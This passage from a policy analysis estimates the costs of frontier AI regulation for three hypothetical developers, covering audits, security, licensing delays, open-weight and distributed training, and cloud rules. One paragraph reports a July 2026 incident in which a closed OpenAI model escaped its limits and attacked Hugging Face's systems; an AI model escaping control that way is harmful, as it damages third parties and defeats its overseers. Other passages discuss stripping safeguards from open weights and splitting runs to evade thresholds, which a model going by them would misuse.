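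The Future Society called these costs negligible, and they probably were for the developers of late 2023. But the table also supports the critics. Compliance costs rise only 1.7-fold when compute rises a hundredfold, so they are nearly all fixed, and the smallest developer spends 19 times as large a share of its investment on compliance as the largest does.

The percentages depend on what the analysis counts as investment. It assumes that a developer buys all its chips and networking equipment, at almost €2 billion for a 10^26 run, because cloud companies often couldn't supply a large enough block of chips. A developer that can rent chips pays far less. The same compliance bill, about $1.5 million, is 1 to 4 percent of the $40 million to $140 million that such a run costs today.

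The analysis also leaves out the costs of improving security, reporting incidents and handling legal disputes. It assumes that every developer already has a team testing its models, which was true of the six companies it considered, but an entrant might have to hire one. The €360,000 for documents and quality management comes almost directly from a 2021 European Commission estimate for high-risk AI products, which put documentation at up to €30,000 and a quality management system at about €330,000. The Future Society argued that a general-purpose model is harder to document but that Article 28b required less detail, so the two differences roughly cancel out, but it offered no data to support this.

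### Hours of paperwork

The only official estimate of the compliance burden of a US compute threshold comes from the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The department estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on compliance and that up to 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, the average would be 333 hours each. The department did not convert the hours into dollars, but at $100 an hour, roughly the rate California's economists have used for lawyers, they come to about $33,000 a year per company.

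An agency has reason to keep such a figure low, since a light burden makes a rule easier to defend. It also has to consider small businesses. The department certified that the rule would not affect them significantly because every company above the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company. That was a fair description of the industry in 2024, but it would be wrong about developer C, which takes in less than $2 million a year. The department defined a small business as one with no more than $47 million in yearly revenue and 1,500 employees.

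Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, suspected that official figures were too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours required. For the Commerce rule's first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, compared with the government's 333. Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the government, but for this rule only Claude's estimate was much higher.

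A more serious problem is that the models had no records of how long companies had spent on such reports, though some companies had answered a mandatory government survey on the same subject in January 2024. A model can list plausible tasks, but its estimates of the hours are guesses. The three models also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the rule would probably have covered. Rinehart described all the estimates as "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a gut check, which seems about right.

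Business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The most specific objection Rinehart reports came from the chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, who thought compliance could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That would be at least $1,700 an hour with the official hours, and still at least $500 an hour with Claude's 1,140 hours.

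In a June 2025 op-ed opposing New York's RAISE Act, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used the same method to estimate that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Over three years, that is 1,630 to 6,010 hours, and the upper figure is roughly the work of one full-time employee over that period. These estimates are probably too high for the law as it stands, because the bill was then stricter than the amended act, which requires no outside audit.

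### What nobody has priced

No one has produced a comparable estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's Code of Practice. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, complained that the final Code burdened signatories more than other developers, but IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports no figure from the group.

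The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the law's costs to the state, such as the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower complaints, but not its costs to developers. The missing estimate matters little for smaller frontier developers, whose duties under the law are modest, but it would be useful to have for the large ones.

People tend to fill this gap with two borrowed figures, that the EU AI Act adds up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system and that compliance can cost up to €400,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both and correctly applies them to AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) stretches the second to "AI systems and models" and the first to affected AI work in general. But the figures concern products that the Act regulates by their use, such as software for screening job applicants, which may cost a few hundred thousand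 euros to build. They also predate the Act's final duties for the largest models.

The two estimates of compliance costs fit frontier developers poorly. Seventeen percent of C's spending is $51 million, more than a hundred times the other estimate of €400,000 (less than half a million dollars), though both supposedly describe the same burden. For A, 17 percent of spending is $10 billion.

### The price of an audit

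Audits are the only compliance item that anyone has priced for frontier developers specifically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they provide. At the lowest level, a small team tests one system through an API for a few weeks and accepts most of what the company tells it without checking. At the second, auditors work for months, read internal safety documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. The top two levels involve continuous access, and the highest is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

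They put the lowest level of audit at $300,000 to $600,000, the second at $1 million or more, and the top two at several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty and show no calculation behind them. They also want more auditing, and several work for organizations that evaluate AI models, which gives them a reason to make audits look affordable but also better knowledge than most people of what the work involves.

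Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, though auditors might use more computing power as the stakes rise, which would cancel the saving. For now, scarcity probably matters more than price. They consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, so a license that required either would exclude every applicant, whatever its budget.

Illinois's audit is much less demanding. According to METR, the auditor checks whether a developer followed the required procedures and its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. The bottom of the price range may be a fair guess for its cost. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would need access to a developer's unredacted records at any time. That is closer to the upper levels, but only A would have to hire an assessor.

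### The same bill for A, B and C

Suppose a license imposed the same duties, and so the same fixed costs, on all three invented developers for 36 months. The low estimate covers one new model at The Future Society's price, a yearly audit at the lowest level, and the fewest hours of paperwork from Rinehart's New York exercise at $100 an hour. The high estimate covers three models, continuous audits at $5 million a year, and the most hours at $395, a rate Rinehart found for outside software engineers.

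| Fixed cost over 36 months | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and documents | $1.5 million | $4.6 million |
| Outside audits | $0.9 million | $15 million |
| Reporting and legal hours | $0.2 million | $2.4 million |
| **Total** | **$2.6 million** | **$22 million** |
| Share of A's AI spending | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| Share of B's AI spending | 0.13% | 1.1% |
| Share of C's AI spending | 0.9% | 7.3% |

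The items overlap somewhat because The Future Society's price already includes an external evaluation and the New York hours include some audit work. This overlap inflates the totals, but they also leave out the cost of security.

The burden on C is 200 times the burden on A, as critics say, but neither total would stop B. Ordinary technical problems could add as much to the cost of its training run. If B's chips ran at about 35 percent of their top speed instead of 40 percent, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $22 million more, and a developer that can't absorb an increase like that shouldn't attempt the run.

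C is a closer case. At the low estimate it would probably pay, but spending seven percent of its budget would mean giving up some experiments or staff. The share of budget may also understate the difficulty. C's revenue of $5 million is less than a quarter of the high total, so the money would have to come from donors or investors. Much of a distributed group's budget may also consist of computing time that its members contribute, which can't be used to pay an auditor.

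The $22 million total is for a license that would treat every developer above 10^26 FLOP like the largest one. Current American laws would cost C much less, because they don't require outside audits of developers with so little revenue.

Compliance costs would matter most to companies that don't yet exist. If a 10^26 FLOP run costs $10 million in 2032, compliance would add about a quarter to that cost under the low estimate of $2.6 million and more than triple it under the high estimate. Fixed compliance costs alone could then decide whether a small company trains a model above the threshold.

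### Security

Unlike paperwork costs, security costs rise with a developer's size because a larger developer has more to protect. If A has 5,000 employees, B has 300 and C has 40, and each developer employs 5 to 10 percent of its staff as security specialists at $400,000 a year each, security would take 0.5 to 1 percent of A's AI spending over 36 months, 0.9 to 1.8 percent of B's and 0.8 to 1.6 percent of C's. The smaller developers would spend at most about twice A's share, whereas a fixed cost would take 30 times A's share from B and 200 times from C.

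But a small team can't always scale security down in proportion. At 5 percent, C would have two security specialists, but keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four. Five specialists would cost C $6 million over the period, or 2 percent of its spending.

It is uncertain how much of this cost a law would add. RAND, a policy research organization whose scale of security levels is widely used, suggests that most frontier developers might already meet much of what the lower levels require. A law requiring those levels would add little cost for such incumbents, while entrants would have to catch up. But entrants that keep their weights private have their own reason to guard them, so they would do some of this catching up without a law.

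The cost of security rises steeply with the skill of the attackers it must stop. The EU's Code requires protection against at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a lead author of RAND's security scale, judged that Google DeepMind's published plan at the time aimed at a level too weak against either criminal syndicates or insiders for some dangerous models. Google has signed the Code, which may therefore have raised costs even for an incumbent.

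The highest level of security protects against the most capable governments. Nevo thinks AI data centers that secure would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably wouldn't be built without government support. Even $20 billion is a third of everything A spends on AI in three years and ten times B's whole budget. No current law requires this level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years, so a developer couldn't comply quickly even if it had the money.

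Nevo proposes that the government build and own such facilities, which would change the effect on competition. If the government rented secure capacity to any qualified developer, B could meet a standard that it could never afford to meet alone. A license that required each applicant to build its own facility would exclude B and possibly A as well. The cost of building one is the only cost in this debate large enough to exclude a developer like B by itself.

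### Forty-five days

None of the estimates above includes the cost of delay. A 45-day delay is a reasonable test case because the FRONTIER Act limits provisional emergency orders to 45 days, and the pre-release access bill that opponents blocked included a wait of the same length.

The narrowest measure of the cost of waiting is interest. A developer that has borrowed $139 million for a training run at 15 percent a year pays about $2.6 million while it waits, which equals the low estimate for total fixed compliance costs.

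A fuller measure is the cash that a developer needs to stay in business in the meantime. It still has to pay its staff and its cloud bills. If each developer spends at its average rate and keeps its average revenue from products already on sale, the wait looks like this:

| During a 45-day wait | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $2.5 billion | $82 million | $12.3 million |
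| Revenue from existing products | $1.6 billion | $8 million | $0.2 million |
| Money to find elsewhere | $0.8 billion | $74 million | $12.1 million |
| Share of 36 months' AI spending | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

Much of this spending is still useful, because the researchers can start on the next model, but the developer needs the money to cover it. B would need $74 million to survive a wait that delayed its income, more than three times the high estimate of its fixed costs. With one unreleased model, B would have more trouble finding that money than A would have finding $800 million. C would need $12 million, between its low and high totals.

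The effect of a licensing wait on competition depends on which developers have to wait. Suppose the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed ones, slightly closer than the four months that Epoch AI estimated in June 2026. If a 45-day wait applied only to the open-weight developer, the lag would grow to four and a half months. If everyone had to wait, it would stay at three. If only the closed models needed a license, because the open ones had used less compute than the threshold, the lag would shrink to a month and a half.

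The same reasoning gives the share of a model's selling time that a wait destroys. If a rival's next release will make the model obsolete L days after it is ready, then

share lost = (own wait − rival's wait) / L

Suppose a developer has 90 days to sell each model. If it waits 45 days for a license while its rival waits none, it loses half of that time. If both wait 45 days, neither loses any selling time, but customers get every model later. If the licensing office approves one developer in 45 days and the other in 90, the second loses half of its selling time.

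The delayed model may also lose value. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A challenger whose model matches what a leader has already shown is therefore selling something that others can copy for less each month. A developer with a new capability would be less affected, unless its rivals were about to announce the same thing.

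The Future Society's assumptions imply a much longer wait than 45 days. Article 28b required compliance before a model reached the market, and The Future Society assumed that an external evaluation of a 10^26 model would take three months and that 90 percent of such models would fail the first attempt. That makes an average of 1.9 evaluations, or 5.7 months. Even if some of the work overlapped with the end of training, a model could spend longer in evaluation than the lag between open and closed models. The Future Society estimated that the evaluators' work would cost €410,000. C's ordinary spending over 5.7 months would be about $47 million, which is around a hundred times as much and nearly a sixth of its budget.

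The 90 percent failure rate was a cautious guess, meant to overstate the fees rather than understate them, and is not a forecast. The Code of Practice suggests a shorter wait, recommending that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release. B can budget for a known wait of four weeks or 45 days when it raises money. It may need to raise about 4 percent more, and an investor willing to risk $2 billion would probably agree to that.

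An open-ended wait is harder to finance, because B can't tell investors how much money it needs. If approval might take two months or eight, B has to raise enough for eight. At its rate of spending, the extra six months require over $330 million, 15 times the high estimate for its audits, evaluations and paperwork. For developers training above 10^26 FLOP today, an open-ended wait is the compliance cost most likely to stop an entrant. It arises only if a developer needs permission before release or an authority can delay the release without a deadline.

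## Duties that fall harder on open-weight and distributed developers

A challenger can budget for a known cost or a fixed wait, but some duties require a developer to control its model after release. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control, however much money it has. AI Frontiers argues that developers who keep custody of their models can therefore comply more easily with licensing, liability and export rules. The size of this advantage depends on the duty.

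### Which duties an open developer can meet

| Duty | Developer that keeps its weights | Developer that publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Can comply | Can comply, but has to test the model without its safeguards too |
| Monitor users | Can comply | Only on a service that it hosts itself |
| Suspend a user | Can comply | Only on a service that it hosts itself |
| Shut down or recall the model | Can comply | Only for its own copies |
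| Secure the weights | Must do so for as long as it keeps the model | Must do so until release |
| Answer for modified copies | Can comply, because it decides who may modify the model | Only by predicting modifications before release |
| Report incidents | Can comply | Can comply for incidents it learns of |

A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests and look for signs of misuse. AI Frontiers, though critical of restrictions on open models, accepts that such controls have measurably lowered several kinds of risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home sends nothing back to the developer. But many people use open models through hosting companies, which could monitor their customers and suspend accounts. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks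 among these hosts. An open developer could therefore operate under a law that placed these duties on whoever runs a model for the public, but not under one that required the developer to monitor every user itself.

Shutdown duties also fall harder on open-weight developers. When California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, its definition of a "full shutdown" covered all copies and derivatives of a model on computers in a person's custody or control. Many open-source developers read this as a duty to switch off strangers' copies. Legislators later limited the definition to training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so an open developer could have complied by shutting down the model on its own machines. The narrower duty would also have done less for safety, because everyone else's copies would have kept running.

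The European Commission's power to order a recall raises a similar question. C could delete its own copies and ask hosting sites to do the same, but open licenses usually let people keep and share what they have downloaded. C could therefore comply with an order that required only those steps, but not with one that required the removal of every copy.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, fall between these readings. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them. It covers copies changed by fine-tuning, pruning or merging, and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. C would have to take down its download page, but someone who already had the weights and worked independently would probably not be bound.

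Closed developers would also find it easier to get an order lifted. The order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A might add a filter within days and resume sales. C couldn't rely on a filter that users can remove, so it might have to train the dangerous ability out of the model before publishing it again. In the meantime, the Secretary of Commerce could renew the order every 90 days.

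The FRONTIER Act's security requirement is easier for open developers to meet because it covers only nonpublic weights. A developer that plans to publish has to guard them for a few months rather than for years. Incident reporting is lighter too, because the 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has enough information to believe an incident has occurred, and an open developer learns less about incidents. The bill makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident but does not define the phrase, so a regulator would have to decide whether publishing the weights counts.

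Responsibility for modified copies is potentially the heaviest duty. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor modified versions posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified copy unless someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about five times the estimated compute used to train Kimi K2.5 from scratch. C would have had to anticipate what strangers might do to its model with tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute. A could have avoided the problem by refusing to let customers fine-tune its model or inspecting the results.

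Neither of the newer regimes goes that far. The EU's guidelines make a modifier responsible only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, so most modified copies have no provider of their own. The FRONTIER Act creates no general liability for modified copies, but its definition of a model's compute is unclear. It counts the original run plus any fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. If that includes an original run by someone else, a startup that spent $5,000 adapting C's model would become a frontier developer itself.

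### What happens when a developer publishes weights

Below 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act exempts developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on a general-purpose model, if they release the model under a free and open-source license with public weights. The Act's other basic duties still apply. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so C would lose it on crossing the threshold.

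An open developer therefore takes on more new duties at 10^25 FLOP than a closed one, which already had to produce the documentation. The documentation would add little to C's costs. Even €30,000, the top of the European Commission's estimate for documenting a high-risk product, would be about 0.01% of its budget. C would have more difficulty keeping risks down after release, as the rules require, because it could no longer change the copies in circulation.

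The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", alongside new features and new fine-tuning options. A change qualifies only if it is significant and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and the Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for deciding which changes qualify. If a change qualifies, the developer would have to publish a report before or at the time of release.

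This clause adds little for a developer like C, which publishes its weights on the first day and owes a report for any new model. It matters more to a company that sells access to a model for a year and then decides to release its weights. If that company is in the top tier, the Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment by the company's licensed assessor. The bill doesn't prohibit the release, but the paperwork and possible delay could discourage incumbents from opening their older models, which many startups use.

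The top tier's standard is a greater obstacle. For a company of Meta's size, a licensed assessor would have to weigh the catastrophic risk of a model that the company could never take back against the model's benefits. C would not need an assessor under the bill, but it would face the same difficulty if a license applied that standard to everyone.

### Why released weights might deserve stricter rules

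The safety argument rests on two facts that both sides accept. Developers can't withdraw published weights, and users can remove the safeguards trained into them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that these safeguards are often easy to remove, though he wants the United States to develop more open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from this loss of control and concludes that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

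The value of being able to withdraw a model can be put roughly in numbers. Suppose that a model turns out to help attackers, that the harm builds up evenly, and that the developer needs d days to notice and withdraw it. Published weights go on causing extra harm until a comparable model would have become freely available anyway, after T days. Then

harm from the open release / harm from the closed release = T / d

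Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If an American company released the weights of a model that matched the best closed ones, T would be about 120 to 210 days. If d is 30 days, the open release would do four to seven times as much harm as the closed one. Under a test that weighs benefits against risks, the open release could pass only if it were correspondingly less likely to be dangerous or had larger benefits.

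The calculation is crude. It assumes that other developers would release a comparable model anyway, which is plausible for Chinese companies outside the reach of American law but not if every country restricted open release. Withdrawing a model does little good if one early misuse causes most of the harm, as it might with a pandemic virus. The advantage of the closed release also disappears if someone steals the weights.

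Critics of stricter treatment generally don't deny the two facts, but they reply that a model's developer is one of many safeguards. AI Frontiers lists others, such as banks that block suspicious payments, software companies that fix vulnerabilities and suppliers that control dangerous materials. In August 2025, it found little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk. Open-weight models have improved considerably since then, so that finding now carries less weight than the argument about other safeguards.

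Attackers also face a practical limit on what they can do with downloaded weights. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that running a powerful model at scale takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large data centers and cost more than most people can afford. A government can still act against misuse at those data centers after the weights are public. The hardware limit weakens as chips improve, and it doesn't apply to small models that run on a laptop.

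A July 2026 security incident gave critics an example of open models helping defenders. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应开源争议，英伟达进一步牵头成立AI联盟* (吕, 2026), a closed OpenAI model escaped its limits and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Restrictions on closed models kept the security team from analyzing the attack quickly with them, and the team contained it with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that no company can restrict, but not how often attackers would benefit from the same freedom.

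The two sides disagree less about remedies than about risk. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that frontier developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and explain their decision to release. An open developer could do all of that, but would object to a rule that treated weight release as unacceptable by default or demanded control it doesn't have.

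### The open-weights dispute of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models.

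American technology companies responded with an open letter on July 24. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the original text with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. The copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of August 3, including Amazon, SpaceX and two companies that work on distributed training, Prime Intellect and Nous Research.

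The letter's signatories granted that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to fund computing access for startups and researchers. They did not mention compute thresholds or licenses in the letter.

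Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei set out the company's position on July 27. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei thought forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Whether open models pose more risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

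Even a test that applies the same standard to open and closed models could produce different results for them. Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer train identical models, each able to help someone make a biological weapon. The closed developer could pass by showing that its filters catch dangerous requests. The open-weight developer would have to show that its model was safe even after a user had removed the safeguards, and it would probably fail. In that case, a license based on the test would let the closed developer sell its model but block the release of the identical open-weight one.

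Critics can fairly describe that outcome as an advantage for incumbents, and Amodei can fairly answer that C's release is riskier. The disagreement would narrow if open developers could make models that lack a dangerous ability altogether. Amodei mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the AI safety company AE Studio have researched, as one promising method. The effect on competition also depends on how many models above the threshold have dangerous abilities. If few do, C can usually publish, but if nearly all do, a neutral test amounts to a ban on open weights at the frontier.

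The letter complicates the view that incumbents want to shut out open competitors. Four of the five companies with the most AI compute signed it, counting SpaceX as the owner of the former xAI. But signing required little of them, because it did not commit anyone to publish anything, and Google and OpenAI still sell their best models as closed services. Many of the other signatories profit when open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers.

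The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In October the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that a lab should get this protection only if it commits to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. The protection would not exempt labs from safety duties.

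The plan would help businesses that build on open models, because many hosts could offer the same model and compete on price. It could hurt C, because A's free models, released on schedule, would compete directly with C's, and the leading labs would have more legal freedom to cooperate. The plan could therefore lower prices while leaving frontier development to the same few labs.

Dille (2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance was pressing lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models, citing lower AI costs across industries.

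### Who is the developer of a distributed run?

A distributed group that publishes its weights faces all the difficulties of an open developer, and there may also be no obvious person to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In the first, a single company trains a model across several of its own data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and the company is clearly the developer. In the second, which they call decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and there may be no central organization in charge. C is an example of the second, though an organization coordinates the work.

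The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or initiated the training of, a model above the threshold. If 300 people supplied equal shares of C's 10^26 FLOP run, each would contribute about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, far below any threshold for frontier duties. Counting each contribution separately would therefore leave the run with no developer. Treating each contributor as having trained the whole model would expose all 300 to fines of up to $1 million a day for a late report. The word "initiated" suggests a more workable reading, in which the organization that designed and launched the run is the developer and the contributors are its suppliers.

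That reading fits the companies that have run the largest projects so far. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research each have staff, investors and a legal address, and can sign a report. Setting up a company or foundation would cost C a tiny part of its $300 million budget. The worry that a distributed group has nobody to sign for it therefore applies mostly to groups that choose not to have a legal entity.

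Some developers want to make training fully decentralized. Kryś and colleagues describe designs in which machines join a run without anyone's approval, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs and exchange updates directly. If a machine fails, the network reorganizes and continues. As of July 2025 no training protocol was fully decentralized, but Prime Intellect had stated this as a goal.

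Courts have faced a similar problem with groups that run cryptocurrency projects through votes by token holders. In 2023 a US federal court held that one of them, Ooki DAO, could be sued and fined as an unincorporated association. A group without a legal entity can therefore still be penalized, and its members may face more personal risk than a company's shareholders would. That risk may deter donors and skilled contributors even if no regulator ever brings a case.

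Having a legal entity isn't enough if that entity can't do what the law requires. A coordinator that assigns work to every machine can obey an order to stop training. In a network without a coordinator, the person who launched the run could be legally responsible for it but unable to stop it. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem and note that the decentralized-AI community recognizes it but has no clear solution.

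Security during training also depends on how the work is divided. In data parallelism, every participating site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and periodically merges its changes with the others. Any site could keep or leak the weights before C had finished testing them. Model parallelism splits the model, so that each machine holds only a part. Pluralis uses this approach mainly so that people with small computers can take part, but it also makes it harder for one participant to take the whole model. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to others mainly to develop it, so sharing unfinished weights among C's contributors would not count as deployment, but posting them publicly would.

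### How large distributed runs are

Training over the internet is hard because the machines have to exchange so much data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Newer methods cut the data exchanged by compressing updates and letting each site train alone for up to 500 steps before it synchronizes. During Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

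The largest such pre-training runs by the end of 2025 were INTELLECT-1, Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model and Nous Research's Consilience 40B. Epoch AI estimates that they used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It also found that Templar, run by Covenant AI, was the fastest active network that it knew of, sustaining 9 × 10^17 operations a second, and was training a 72-billion-parameter model. The table compares these figures with the legal thresholds, along with two reference points that Epoch AI uses for how large such networks might grow.

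| Run or network | FLOP | Growth needed to reach 10^25 | Growth needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 167-fold | 1,667-fold |
| Top of the range for completed and active runs | 6 × 10^23 | 17-fold | 167-fold |
| Templar at its late-2025 speed for 100 days | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.3-fold | 13-fold |
| A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | Already above | 5-fold |
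| A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion | 3 × 10^27 | Already above | Already above |

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins. Kryś and colleagues warn that its speed doesn't translate directly to AI training, which is a different kind of work, so its row in the table is probably an overestimate.

C, with a run above 10^26 FLOP, is therefore a possible future case. Its $300 million budget is about twice the roughly $145 million that the field's six most prominent startups had together raised by mid-2025. Even Prime Intellect used conventional, centralized training for its larger INTELLECT-3 model.

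But distributed runs have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that their compute rose 600,000-fold from 2020 to late 2025, or about 20-fold a year, against roughly 5-fold a year for frontier models. If a run uses R FLOP today and the largest runs grow g-fold a year, they reach a threshold of T FLOP after

log(T / R) / log(g)

years. Starting from 6 × 10^23 at the end of 2025 and growing 20-fold a year, distributed runs would pass 10^25 FLOP after 11 months and 10^26 after about 20 months, in the late summer of 2027. If growth slowed to 5-fold a year, they would reach the EU's threshold in the autumn of 2027 and the American one in early 2029.

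Growth of 20-fold a year can't last long. Epoch AI thinks distributed networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute than in 2025, which at the top of the 2025 range means 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but only part of it is above the American one. Epoch suggests the current pace could last three to six years, though at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three.

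A FLOP count also makes a distributed model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI reports experiments in which spreading training over eight sites had the same effect as cutting compute 1.5-fold, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data center for the same result. These figures imply that training over n sites takes roughly n^0.195 times as much compute, or about 3 times as much for 300 sites. C's 10^26 FLOP model would therefore perform like one that A had trained with about 3 × 10^25, but a fixed threshold would ignore this loss. The loss may be smaller in practice, since INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as a conventional model trained with similar compute at the same time.

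The decentralists' fear that a threshold would let governments decide who may train is premature under the American laws, because at the end of 2025 no distributed run had reached 1% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The EU's threshold is much closer, and a distributed run that kept to the trend would be crossing it about now. A distributed group in Europe would then owe the full set of systemic-risk duties whatever its revenue, whereas the American laws would at first require only short reports. Distributed runs could reach the American threshold within two or three years if lawmakers leave it at 10^26.

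Losing these groups would reduce competition at the frontier only slightly. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to match the largest companies' compute this decade, and Kryś and colleagues note that those companies can adopt any technique that proves useful. The loss would mainly affect people who want large open models from someone other than a big company.

### Duties on cloud providers

Rules for cloud companies could affect distributed groups before any model threshold does. A developer could evade a compute threshold by splitting one training run among several cloud companies, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. They suggest checking customers' identities, monitoring computing jobs and building controls into chips, and they think cloud companies would have to share information to catch a split run. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a limited version of these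 measures that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs.

An honest distributed run looks much like a run split up to evade the threshold. It consists of many modest jobs with different providers, exchanging data at intervals over the internet. Cloud companies that checked only the size of each customer's job would miss both C's contributors and an evader. Looking for linked jobs would reveal both, but a cautious provider might refuse the business rather than work out which jobs were honest. Each contributor might have to explain a project that somebody else runs, and C would have no license application or appeal in which to respond.

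The 2023 executive order avoided this problem because its reporting duty for computing clusters covered only machines in a single data center with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Templar's effective speed in late 2025 was less than a hundredth of that, and its machines were scattered. A later rule aimed at training runs split across sites would have to drop the single-site condition. It would still miss contributors who own their machines, so strict checks on cloud customers would give distributed groups a reason to move to hardware that no provider monitors.

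## How a licensing office can favor established developers

A license depends on officials' judgment, so two equally safe applicants can get different treatment. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for approving frontier models, describes an application in enough detail to identify where this could happen. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft and assigns the work to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

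### One application from filing to decision

Suppose that developers A, B and C each plan a model above 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the process begins.

Each developer first talks informally with the office about which design features it is likely to accept as safe and sketches a schedule with it. The only formal requirement at this stage is a report of the compute the developer plans to use. A knows the officials from its last model and can drop a doubtful design early, while B is new to them. The office may also require approval for a model below the threshold if its design is unusual. Officials could reasonably call distributed training unusual, so C might need approval for a model that A could train without it.

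Next, the office appoints a Board of its own officials and independent machine-learning experts. The Board decides how closely to supervise the project, based partly on the applicant's maturity and its experience with the process. That criterion explicitly favors A. A small change to an existing model may not need a Board at all, which helps only developers that already have a model.

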